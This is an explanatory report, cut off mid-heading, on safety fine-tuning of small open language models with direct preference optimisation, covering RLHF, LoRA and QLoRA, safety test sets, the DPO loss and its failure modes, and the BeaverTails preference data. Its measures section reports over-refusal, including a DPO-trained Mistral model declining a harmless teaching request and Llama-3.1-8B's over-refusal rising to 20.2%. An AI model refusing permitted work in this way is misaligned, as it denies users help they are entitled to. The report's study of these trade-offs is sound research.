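# Safety fine-tuning of small open language models with direct preference optimisation

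## Background: small open models and training on preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one answer as better. In safety fine-tuning, the better answer is usually the safer one, such as a refusal rather than working instructions for a burglary. Training makes the safer answer more likely relative to the other. DPO is popular for open models with roughly 0.3 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that a model learns) because a university group or a small company can train a model of that size on a single graphics processor (GPU).

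### Base models, instruction-tuned models and open weights

A base model is trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. When given a question, it continues the text, perhaps with an answer or perhaps with more questions, as on an exam sheet. An instruction-tuned model, also called a chat model, is a base model that developers have trained further to answer requests.

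Next-token prediction does not distinguish harmful continuations from harmless ones. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described this as a mismatch of objectives, because predicting how a web page continues is a different task from helping a user safely. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) likewise attributes the harmfulness of base models to a training objective that contains no norms for how to use language. If the training text contains questions about poisons followed by answers, the model is likely to answer a question about poisons.

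How often this happens depends on the model. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) tested eight open base models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Seven of them gave unsafe answers to between 26% and 39% of the requests. Base models often fail to answer anything properly, which probably keeps these figures down; the same seven scored only 1.5 to 2.1 out of 5 for helpfulness on a set of hard but ordinary prompts. The eighth, Qwen-3-8B, scored 3.7 for helpfulness and gave unsafe answers to only 7% of the harmful requests, which suggests that its pre-training already included a good deal of instruction-like text. After training on a general-purpose instruction dataset, which taught them to answer harmful questions along with ordinary ones, all eight became less safe, with unsafe answers to 36% to 44% of the requests.

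A model has "open weights" if its developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download the model, run it and train it further. Of the eight models, Mistral NeMo, Qwen3, Yi-1.5 and OLMo 3 use the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while Llama, Gemma and Falcon come with their developers' own terms. A company that runs a model on its own machines can filter requests and answers, but someone who downloads the weights can leave the filters off, so any protection the model has must be in the weights themselves.

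### The order of training and the three stages of RLHF

Developers usually train a language model in three steps. Pre-training produces the base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate given answers token by token, which teaches it to answer a request and then stop. Preference training comes last and uses comparisons between answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. A comparison also includes an example of what to avoid, which SFT data lack.

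The classic form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has three stages of its own, of which SFT is the first. Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of 40 contractors:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked answers that the model had produced. On these rankings, covering 33,000 prompts, the team trained a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and gives out a single score.
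3. The language model wrote fresh answers to 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the language model towards higher scores.

The third stage of RLHF normally includes a penalty that keeps the language model from moving too far from the SFT model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty the language model can collapse into repeating a single high-scoring answer.

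Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, an encouraging result for small models.

### Why small open models get DPO

RLHF is awkward to run. Its reinforcement learning stage must keep four models in memory at once, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024). DPO needs two, the model being trained and a reference model, which is a frozen copy usually taken at the end of SFT. DPO doesn't require training or running a reward model, and the model writes no new answers during training, because the DPO loss is computed directly from the probabilities of the two answers in each pair.

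The hardware used for RLHF and DPO differs accordingly. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) built their safety dataset around models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, partly because RLHF at that size is economical, fitting on one machine with eight 80 GB GPUs. Cherednichenko and Klypa ran all their experiments, including DPO, on one 96 GB GPU. In *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, Pant (2025) trained Meta's OPT-350M on a GPU from Google's Colab notebook service. This comparison slightly overstates DPO's hardware savings, because both single-GPU projects also used the memory-saving techniques described below, which are available for RLHF too.

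Data are the other saving. Collecting preferences means paying annotators, and DPO can train directly on comparisons that someone else has collected and published.

Research on small models also meets a practical need, since Pant observes that start-ups, student groups and small companies deploy them, sometimes in base versions with no safety training. These users cannot simply rely on findings from large models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that RLHF lowered their smaller models' scores on a wide range of ordinary language tests, a loss they called an "alignment tax", while the scores of their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models held steady or improved. They warned against extrapolating from small models to large ones, and presumably the same caution applies to extrapolating from large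 models to small ones.

### LoRA and QLoRA

Training a model takes much more memory than running it, because the usual optimiser stores extra numbers for every weight it adjusts. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which avoids most of this extra memory use. It freezes the original weights, places a pair of thin matrices beside each chosen weight matrix, and trains only the thin ones. The product of each pair has the same shape as the original matrix and is added to it as a correction.

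Fully training a square matrix with 4,096 rows adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead trains two thin matrices. At width 16, which Cherednichenko and Klypa used, these hold about 131,000 numbers in total, less than 1% as many. One of the two starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. After training, the user can add their product to the original matrix, and the model then runs as fast as before. On GPT-3, LoRA cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

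*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) goes further by storing each frozen weight in 4 bits instead of 16, using a set of values spaced to suit the bell-shaped distribution that trained weights tend to follow. The software expands the weights to 16 bits whenever it computes with them, and the thin matrices stay at 16 bits throughout. Fine-tuning a model of 65 billion parameters this way takes less than 48 GB of memory, compared with more than 780 GB for ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning. For small models, the saving makes training possible on a consumer graphics card. *FinLoRA* (2024) measured 30.9 GB for fine-tuning Llama 3.1-8B with 16-bit weights and 8.7 GB with 4-bit weights. By October 2025, the survey *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) described QLoRA as a standard technique among users of Meta's Llama models.

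Dettmers and colleagues found that QLoRA matched full 16-bit fine-tuning, as long as every linear layer had its own pair of thin matrices. They tested language understanding, general knowledge and instruction following, but not whether a compressed model learns to refuse as well as an uncompressed one.

### Measures and test sets

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that get an unsafe answer, so lower is safer. The harmless ratio is the share of answers that a judge rates as safe, so higher is safer. When both are measured on the same harmful prompts with the same judge, they add up to 100%. In these tests, an "attack" is often a harmful question asked outright. Cherednichenko and Klypa, for example, leave jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a request or trick the model into complying) to future work.

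Both measures depend heavily on the judge and the prompts. Pant selected 50 prompts containing the words "kill", "murder" or "rape", had a reward model score the answers, and counted any answer above a chosen threshold as harmless. The untrained OPT-350M was harmless 42% of the time by that standard, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points because there were only 50 prompts. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) used 140 prompts spread evenly over 14 kinds of harm and compared their own classifier, GPT-4 and human annotators as judges. The harmless ratios from these two projects are therefore not meaningfully comparable.

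A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Cherednichenko and Klypa give the example of a DPO-trained Mistral model that declined to explain how to make a harmless virtual virus for teaching purposes. In their tests of Llama-3.1-8B, DPO cut the attack success rate on HarmBench from 39.1% to 3.2%, but over-refusal on a test called XSTest rose from 3.0% to 20.2%. They also caution that a model whose output has degenerated can have a low attack success rate because its answers are too incoherent to help an attacker.

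Five test sets recur in this literature. The sizes below are those that Cherednichenko and Klypa give.

| Test set | What it tests |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | Compliance with 450 harmful requests, including some about copyright and some that come with added context |
| AdvBench | Compliance with 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusal across a broad range of potentially unsafe instructions: 9,200 in full, 540 in the base set |
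| XSTest | Over-refusal on 250 safe prompts that look unsafe, with 200 truly unsafe prompts for contrast |
| OR-Bench | Over-refusal on a much larger scale: 81,000 prompts, with a hard subset of 1,320 |

### How the field developed

RLHF for harmlessness dates from April 2022, when Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published models trained on two separate sets of comparisons. Crowdworkers built the helpfulness set by picking the better of two answers, and the harmlessness set by trying to provoke harmful answers and picking the more harmful one. Models trained on helpfulness alone were far easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained on both sets. The team suspected, though, that conversations steered towards ever worse answers were a poor way to teach good ones. In December, *Constitutional AI* (2022) again reported that the model trained on both sets was significantly more harmless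 than the helpful-only model.

Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in May 2023, the same month as QLoRA. They tested it on controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, but not safety, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The data for a safety version came in July, when Ji and colleagues at Peking University released BeaverTails, a large public dataset with separate human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. They used it for RLHF. By October, *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) had trained a multi-objective form of DPO on 10,000 BeaverTails examples.

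The successor dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, followed in June 2024 and appeared at the ACL conference in 2025. Since 2024, much of the work has modified DPO itself. Wachi and colleagues proposed a stepwise method for training under safety constraints in April 2024. SafeDPO (Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds a yes-or-no safety label for each answer to the loss. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) attributes part of the trouble with DPO to overfitting, in which the model learns one answer in a pair better than the other. Its variant of DPO adjusts the strength of training on each answer to compensate. Cherednichenko and Klypa's method, Suan, aims to keep most of DPO's safety gain with much less over-refusal.

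### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether DPO makes a small model safer and what side effects it has. Mathematical analysis shows what the loss rewards under ideal assumptions, which real training runs seldom meet. Records and audits of the datasets show what the annotators judged, how often they agreed and which harms they never saw. No training method can recover a distinction that is missing from the labels. Controlled experiments are the best guide to causes, as long as they change one thing at a time, such as the choice of preferred answer, the starting model or a training setting like the learning rate. Measurements inside the model can help distinguish a lasting change from refusals that only mask the old behaviour. Direct comparisons with RLHF can help show whether DPO, which needs less compute, gives up any safety, but only if both methods had similar data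 and equally careful tuning.

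## How DPO turns preference pairs into a training signal

DPO and RLHF start from the same objective, which is to earn a high reward while keeping the model close to a reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used a few lines of algebra to turn this objective into a loss that can be computed from fixed preference pairs.

### From a reward to a loss

Let x stand for a prompt, y for a response, and π(y | x) for the probability that a language model π gives to that response. RLHF looks for the model that maximises

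average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward and π_ref is the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). Both this average and the average reward are taken over responses sampled from π. The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as π produces responses that the reference model would rarely produce. A larger β penalises this divergence more heavily.

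PPO searches for a good π step by step, but the objective also has an exact solution, and this result predates DPO. The trick is to move the reward inside the logarithm. Multiply the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r(x, y)/β), then divide by the sum of these products over all responses, Z(x), so that the results add up to one. This gives a new distribution, π_best, and the objective becomes

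β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_best)

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum lies at π = π_best:

π_best(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Suppose the reference model has only two possible responses when asked how to steal from a shop. It declines 10% of the time and gives instructions 90% of the time. If the reward for declining is 0.3 higher and β is 0.1, the odds of declining rise by a factor of e³, about 20, and the best policy (a model viewed as a way of choosing responses) declines 69% of the time. If β is 0.3, the odds rise by a factor of only 2.7, and the best policy declines 23% of the time.

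Nobody can use this formula directly on a real model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. DPO avoids the sum by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π_best(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

Every language model is the best policy for some reward. That reward equals β times the model's log-probability ratio to the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call the scaled ratio the implicit reward.

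The last ingredient is a model of how people choose. Bradley and Terry proposed it in 1952 for paired comparisons, and RLHF uses it to fit reward models. The probability that an annotator prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A reward difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference counts, and β · log Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so the sum over 10⁴⁷⁰ responses cancels. What remains is the DPO loss for one pair:

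loss = −log σ(margin)

margin = β · (log-ratio of the preferred response − log-ratio of the rejected response)

The log-ratio of a response is its log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under the reference model. DPO uses an implicit reward proportional to this log-ratio. Training minimises the same loss that RLHF uses to fit a reward model, averaged over all preference pairs, but with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's score.

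Rafailov and colleagues also proved that this substitution does not limit which preferences a reward function can represent. Two reward functions that differ only by a prompt-dependent term predict the same choices and have the same best policy. Every group of reward functions that differ only in this way includes one that equals β times a log-ratio, provided the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability.

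The DPO loss has no term for safety. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from this derivation and points out that people sometimes prefer an unsafe response. If an annotator marked a helpful but dangerous answer as better, DPO trains the model towards it.

### What the gradient does

The gradient gives the direction and size of each change to the weights. For one pair it is

gradient = −β · σ(−margin) · [∇ log π(preferred response) − ∇ log π(rejected response)]

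The optimiser moves against the gradient, so the bracketed term pushes the preferred response's log-probability up and the rejected response's down, with equal weight on both.

The factor σ(−margin) scales each pair's effect on the model. It is the probability, under the implicit reward, of ordering the two responses wrongly. It starts at 0.5, when the model and its reference are identical. It rises towards one if the model orders the pair wrongly and falls towards zero as the margin grows, so pairs that the model already orders correctly have little further influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method, which raised the probability of preferred responses and lowered that of rejected ones without this factor, produced meaningless text on summarisation and dialogue.

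β appears both in front of the gradient and inside the margin. Its effect inside the margin is what is meant to keep the model near the reference. To reach a margin of 2.5, at which the weight is down to 0.08, the two log-ratios must be 25 apart if β is 0.1, but only 5 apart if β is 0.5. With a larger β, the push fades after a smaller departure from the reference model.

### One safety pair in numbers

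This example reuses the shoplifting prompt, now with a preferred response that declines and a rejected response that explains a method. Suppose the reference model gives the refusal a log-probability of −40 and the instructions −30, summing natural logarithms over each response's tokens. The table shows two hypothetical training runs with β = 0.1.

| | Before training | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
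| Log-probability of the refusal | −40 | −38 | −44 |
| Log-probability of the instructions | −30 | −33 | −39 |
| Log-ratio of the refusal | 0 | +2 | −4 |
| Log-ratio of the instructions | 0 | −3 | −9 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| Gradient weight, σ(−margin) | 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.378 |

In run A, the refusal becomes about 7 times more likely than before and the instructions about 20 times less likely, as desired. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.474.

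In run B the refusal becomes about 55 times *less* likely. The instructions become about 8,100 times less likely, so the log-ratios are again 5 apart and the loss is again 0.474. The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios, so it can fall without the preferred response becoming more likely. Probabilities add up to one, so the probability that both responses lost has gone to responses outside the pair, which may be other refusals, other ways of stealing, or gibberish. A fall in the preferred response's probability during training is called likelihood displacement, and researchers have measured it in real models. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for DPO in the open-source training library TRL, DPO typically widens the margin by making the rejected response less likely rather than by making the preferred one more likely.

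The example also shows a second reason why a falling loss may not mean a safer model. In both runs the instructions are still about 150 times more likely than the refusal after training, down from about 22,000 times. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this situation. DPO measures progress relative to the reference model, so its loss can fall while the model still favours the rejected response, and the gradient weight shrinks before the model comes to favour the chosen one. How serious this is depends on β. In the example the two responses become equally likely when the log-ratios are 10 apart. With β = 0.1 the gradient weight at that point is still 0.27, but with β = 0.5 it is 0.007, so the pair has little further effect on the model.

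Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF share an objective only if RLHF's own best policy favours the preferred response in every pair. That seems too strong. The derivation needs the difference in reward between two responses, and the formula for this difference holds whichever response the best policy favours. In the earlier example with a 90% tendency to give instructions, a reward difference of 0.2 at β = 0.1 yields a best policy that declines only 45% of the time. RLHF would train towards that 45%, and so would DPO with unlimited and suitably mixed labels. Yang and colleagues are still right to warn that a low DPO loss on safety pairs is weak evidence that a model refuses. Checking whether it does requires sampling its answers.

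### The training loop

On a chat model, one training step with a library such as TRL runs as follows.

1. The program takes a prompt with its preferred and rejected responses and puts them into the model's chat template, the pattern of markers that shows where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. TRL does this automatically for data stored as conversations. Data stored as plain text get no template, so the user must add one, or else the model trains on a format that it will not meet in use.
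2. It splits the text into tokens and joins the prompt to each response, which makes two sequences. By default TRL cuts off whatever exceeds 1,024 tokens.
3. It masks the prompt and any padding, so that only the tokens of the response count.
4. The model in training reads both sequences. At each position it gives a probability for every possible next token, and the program looks up the log-probability of the token that actually follows and adds these up over the response. The reference model does the same. This yields four sums.
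5. The program computes the two log-ratios, the margin and the loss, works out the gradient, and updates the weights of the model in training. The reference model stays as it was.

Masking the prompt matters less in DPO than in SFT, where an unmasked prompt would train the model to write users' questions. In DPO, the prompt's tokens add the same amount to both log-ratios and cancel in the margin. Padding doesn't cancel, because the shorter response has more of it, so it still needs to be masked.

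In both models, TRL switches off dropout, the random disabling of parts of a network during training. If the reference model is a copy of the starting model, as it is by default, both log-ratios are then zero at the first step and the loss is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. A clearly different first value usually means there is a set-up error, such as a mismatched reference model.

The reference model need not stay in memory throughout training. Its log-probabilities for the dataset never change, so TRL can compute them all beforehand and then unload it. With LoRA, one copy of the weights can serve as both models, because switching off the adapter (the thin matrices LoRA adds) turns the model in training back into the one it started as. However, if the user has also done SFT with LoRA and continues with the same adapter, switching it off gives the model from before SFT. Merging the SFT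 adapter into the weights first, or keeping a frozen copy of it, avoids this. DPO also works on an ordinary language model, whereas the PPO trainer, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* from 2024, expects one with an additional output for estimating value.

During training, TRL reports the average implicit reward of the preferred and the rejected responses, the margin between them, and an "accuracy", which is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. Runs A and B would both score 100% on the shoplifting pair, even though the instructions remain far more likely than the refusal. Telling the runs apart requires the log-probability of the preferred response, which TRL reports separately.

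### A minimum that RLHF rules out

Both responses can lose probability, as in Run B. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that this can go to an extreme. Their Theorem 4.1 considers RLHF that fits a reward model to a dataset and then fully optimises a policy against it. Every policy this produces also minimises the DPO loss on the same dataset, but some policies that minimise the DPO loss are not RLHF solutions.

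It follows from the derivation that DPO can reach every RLHF solution. The formula for π_best turns a reward model that fits the preferences as well as possible into a policy. That policy's implicit reward equals the original reward, apart from the term that cancels, so its DPO loss equals the reward model's loss. No policy can have a lower loss, because every policy defines a reward model through its implicit reward. DPO can therefore inherit the errors of reward models. If RLHF can exploit a flaw in a reward fitted to the data, a policy with the same flaw also minimises the DPO loss.

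Xu and colleagues give a counterexample for the other half of the theorem, with three answers and a single preference pair. Here, responses to the shoplifting prompt replace their abstract answers.

| | Declines (preferred) | Explains a method (rejected) | A response absent from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One minimiser of the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| RLHF solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

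If the model declines with probability a and explains a method with probability b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). The loss is at its minimum of zero whenever b is zero and a is positive. A model that never explains a method but declines only 10% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that always declines, and the remaining 90% of the probability can go to a response that no annotator has seen.

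RLHF excludes this policy because of the KL term. The formula for π_best multiplies each reward factor by the reference model's probability, so a response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Equivalently, the divergence in the objective contains 0.9 · log(0.9/0), which is infinite, so no finite reward can offset it. RLHF measures movement away from the reference model on responses that the model being trained has just written, so a model that had drifted to the third response would write it often and be penalised each time. DPO, however, compares the models only on the two responses in each pair.

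In a real model no response has a probability of exactly zero, so the protection is only partial. If the reference model gave the third response a probability of one in a million, RLHF with β = 0.1 would still move 90% of the probability there if the reward model scored that response about 1.5 points above the refusal. More generally, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) show in *The Importance of Online Data* that if a reward model's scores all lie between −R and R, the KL divergence of the RLHF solution from the reference model is at most 2R/β. Developers can cap a reward model's scores, but DPO's implicit reward has no natural cap because a log-ratio can grow without limit.

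Xu and colleagues also tested the idea on a toy problem with eight prompts, eight responses and preference pairs that covered only some of the combinations. DPO raised the probability of one response that the pairs didn't cover from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO, with its KL penalty, kept their probabilities low.

### Does the counterexample matter for real models?

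Song and colleagues object that the counterexample lets DPO's implicit reward be arbitrarily wrong and assumes that annotators always prefer the same answer, which under the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward. They then prove a stronger result without either assumption. If the implicit reward is only 0.01 too low on every response that the reference model can produce, then with β = 0.1 each of those responses gets 90.5% of its proper probability. The remaining 9.5% of the total probability can go to a response that the reference model would never produce, which makes the KL divergence infinite.

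This problem does not require a zero in the reference model either. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, assume that the reference model gives every response some probability, that no response appears in more than one pair, and that the model can set the probability of each response independently. Under these assumptions, the DPO loss approaches its minimum whenever the probabilities of the rejected responses fall to zero and the preferred ones keep some probability, however small. Changing β does not prevent this, because β affects how fast training approaches such a solution but not which solutions minimise the loss.

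Independent probabilities are the least realistic of these assumptions, since a language model computes all its responses from the same weights. Fisch and colleagues therefore also study a simple model with shared weights, which scores a response by its word counts and ignores word order. In this model, DPO moves probability towards strings that repeat whichever word best separates the preferred response from the rejected one. If "I can't help" is preferred to "I can help", such a string would be "can't can't can't". The preferred response loses probability faster when the two responses are similar.

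Shared weights can also help DPO. Song and colleagues describe a case in which the best of three responses is missing from the data. Because the model scores responses by shared features, training on the two worse responses can lower the probability of both and raise that of the missing one. Similarly, training on pairs in which a hesitant refusal is preferred to full instructions might teach a model to refuse firmly. The probability taken from the responses in the pairs could move to better refusals or to something worse, depending on the model and the data as well as the loss.

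Adding the missing penalty partly fixes this. HyPO, a variant of DPO from Song and colleagues, has the model write some responses during training and penalises their divergence from the reference model, without needing a reward model. They tested it on summarising Reddit posts with two small Pythia models. At 1.4 billion parameters, the KL divergence after training was 27.1 with HyPO and 44.9 with DPO; at 2.8 billion, it was 49.0 and 69.0. GPT-4, as judge, also preferred HyPO's summaries somewhat more often. The task was unrelated to safety, but the result shows that ordinary DPO leaves a good deal of avoidable drift in models of this size.

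### What the theory leaves to experiment

DPO has the same optimum as RLHF if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the language model is flexible enough to represent the best policy, training finds the true minimum, and the data determine the reward of every response. Song and colleagues consider the last assumption unrealistic because it requires the implicit reward to be exactly right for every prompt and response. They prove a weaker guarantee that tolerates errors, but it requires that no policy give any response more than C times its probability under the reference model, and it weakens in proportion to C. With 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses, C would have to be at least 10⁴⁷⁰, which makes the guarantee too weak to be useful for a language model in practice. RLHF needs such a limit only for policies close to the reference model.

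The effect of β depends on how many labels each preference pair has. If many annotators compare the same refusal with the same instructions and 73% prefer the refusal, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1. At β = 0.1, this puts the log-ratios 10 apart, and separating them further would raise the loss. But preference datasets often have a single label for each pair, so a wider margin always lowers the loss. In practice, training ends when the developer stops it, and no formula gives the right time. The learning rate and the number of steps therefore help determine how far the log-ratios separate, along with β. Stopping early is a compromise, as Fisch and colleagues note, because pairs of similar responses may already be degrading while the model has barely learned from the more distinct ones.

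The source of the responses also matters. Rafailov and colleagues assume that both responses in a pair come from the SFT model that serves as the reference. When that model is not available, they recommend first fine-tuning on the preferred responses, to bring the reference model closer to the data. This is usually the case when a public safety dataset is applied to a newer model, which did not write the responses and might never write them. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) criticises the original DPO paper for leaving the source of the responses out of its analysis, and questions whether any fixed dataset covers enough of what a strong model can say. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, still describes generalisation beyond the preference data as the central risk, both for reward models and for direct losses such as DPO's.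 Safety training therefore depends on which prompts and responses the public datasets contain.

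## What the safety preference datasets record and what they miss

Three public datasets recur in work on the safety of small open models: BeaverTails, its successor PKU-SafeRLHF, and Anthropic's older HH-RLHF. All three contain comparisons between answers to provocative prompts, but their annotators followed different rules for judging the answers. The rules matter because DPO trains the model to favour every preferred response, whatever the annotator's reason for choosing it.

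### Building BeaverTails

Ji and colleagues began with more than 28,000 red-team prompts, questions meant to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. They took these from an Anthropic dataset and a safety test for Chinese language models. The sources contained conversations, so the team kept only the opening question of each and added context where a question seemed too terse. The prompts average 13.6 words.

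Alpaca-7B, an early Llama model fine-tuned to follow instructions, then wrote several answers to each prompt. The team set the sampling temperature to 1.5, which flattens the model's next-token probabilities. A token that is normally 100 times more likely than another becomes only about 22 times more likely. This produces varied answers but also some gibberish.

To judge the answers, the team recruited over 70 crowdworkers through AIJet Data, a labelling company, from about 200 candidates. All had at least a college-level education, and each had to match the researchers' answers on at least 90% of a screening test. They worked in two stages:

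1. A worker checked a prompt and its answer against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech and theft to self-harm and animal abuse. The pair received the label "safe" only if it posed no risk in any category. Workers judged the prompt and answer together, so a good answer could make a dangerous question safe, while "I agree!" in reply to a bigoted statement made an unsafe pair.
2. A worker ranked several answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness ranking ignored law and morality, so a detailed plan for a crime outranked a vague one. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe answer had to stand above every unsafe one. Among safe answers, one that offered advice or explained the law stood above a bare refusal.

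The two rankings can therefore conflict. On prompts like these, DPO on the helpfulness ranking alone would teach a model to help with crimes.

The full release contains 333,963 labelled prompt-and-answer pairs, of which 55.36% are unsafe, and 361,903 comparisons for each of the two rankings. The data are less varied than these totals suggest. An average of 3.34 workers labelled each pair, so only 99,734 pairs are distinct, and those pairs come from 16,851 prompts. A smaller release, BeaverTails-30k, has 30,207 pairs from 7,774 prompts, with each pair labelled by one worker.

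### Which release holds preference pairs

Papers use the names of these datasets loosely. The BeaverTails paper describes safety labels and comparisons between answers as parts of one dataset, but they were published as two. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) checked the labels in both in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*. In the dataset published as BeaverTails, each record had a prompt, one answer and a safety label. The comparisons were in a companion dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, which had more than 300,000 records, each with a prompt, two answers and a safety label for each answer.

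In 2024 the Peking University group reused the name PKU-SafeRLHF for the dataset described below, which has new prompts and 166,800 comparisons. Researchers who report training on "SafeRLHF" may therefore have used either dataset. Those who report DPO on "BeaverTails" may have used ready-made comparisons or built their own pairs by matching safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt. These options can produce quite different training data.

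### How often the annotators agreed

In the full BeaverTails release, two workers gave the same safety label 81.68% of the time. They agreed on 62.39% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons. Workers choosing at random would agree on half of the comparisons, so agreement on harmlessness was only about 11 points above chance.

Agreement is not accuracy, but a simple model connects them. Suppose that every item has a right answer, that each worker finds it with probability p, and that errors are independent and equally likely in both directions. Two workers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

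agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

Each worker would then be right about 90% of the time on safety labels, 75% on helpfulness and 73% on harmlessness. Under the same assumptions, a majority vote of three workers would be right 97% of the time on safety labels and 82% on harmlessness, so taking a majority vote before training would remove many errors.

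The model also assumes that all items are equally hard, which is false. The three judges that Ji and colleagues compared (human annotators, GPT-4 and a classifier) disagreed more often about two Alpaca models than about Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, whose answers were mostly safe. At the opposite extreme, every worker gets the obvious items right and guesses on the rest, agreeing by luck on half of those. To produce 81.68% agreement, 63% of the items would then have to be obvious, and workers would be right only 82% of the time overall. The truth probably lies between this extreme and equal difficulty.

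| Judgement | Agreement between workers | Accuracy if all items are equally hard | Accuracy if items are either obvious or guesswork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety label | 81.68% | 90% | 82% |
| Helpfulness comparison | 62.39% | 75% | 62% |
| Harmlessness comparison | 60.91% | 73% | 61% |

The ranking rule for harmlessness makes some comparisons easy and others hard. If one answer is labelled safe and the other unsafe, the labels determine the order, so workers who see the same labels must agree. If a fifth of the comparisons were of this kind, agreement on the rest would have to be about 51%, barely better than chance, to give 60.91% overall. If the share were much larger, agreement on the rest would have to be worse than chance.

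But a larger share is plausible. With 55% of pairs unsafe, about half of all comparisons would set a safe answer against an unsafe one if the two labels were unrelated. Answers to the same prompt tend to be alike, which lowers this figure, but probably not enough. Workers may often have seen different safety labels when ranking the same answers. Either way, a comparison between two unsafe answers is likely to be much less reliable than the 73% average.

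The assumption of independent errors also looks doubtful. If a tenth of the safety labels were wrong at random, no classifier could match more than 90% of the labels it had not seen, because it could not predict the mistakes. A cost model that Ji and colleagues trained on BeaverTails-30k matched 95.6%. BeaverTails-30k may have cleaner labels than the larger release, which the agreement figures come from. But workers may also make the same mistakes, for instance by reacting to the same words, and a classifier can learn these. Shared mistakes raise agreement without raising accuracy, and DPO would train them into the model along with the correct judgements.

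Finally, some items may have no right answer. In the first weeks, researchers and annotators disagreed about whether a false answer counts as harmful and how an assistant should discuss topics such as gun control or the legalisation of marijuana. The researchers rejected every batch for two weeks. They then introduced the two-stage procedure, and over two months the annotators' agreement with them rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. That is close to the 90% accuracy in the simple model, but it measures how well the annotators had learned the researchers' standard. People with other standards might still disagree with the labels.

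### PKU-SafeRLHF: more categories and help from GPT-4

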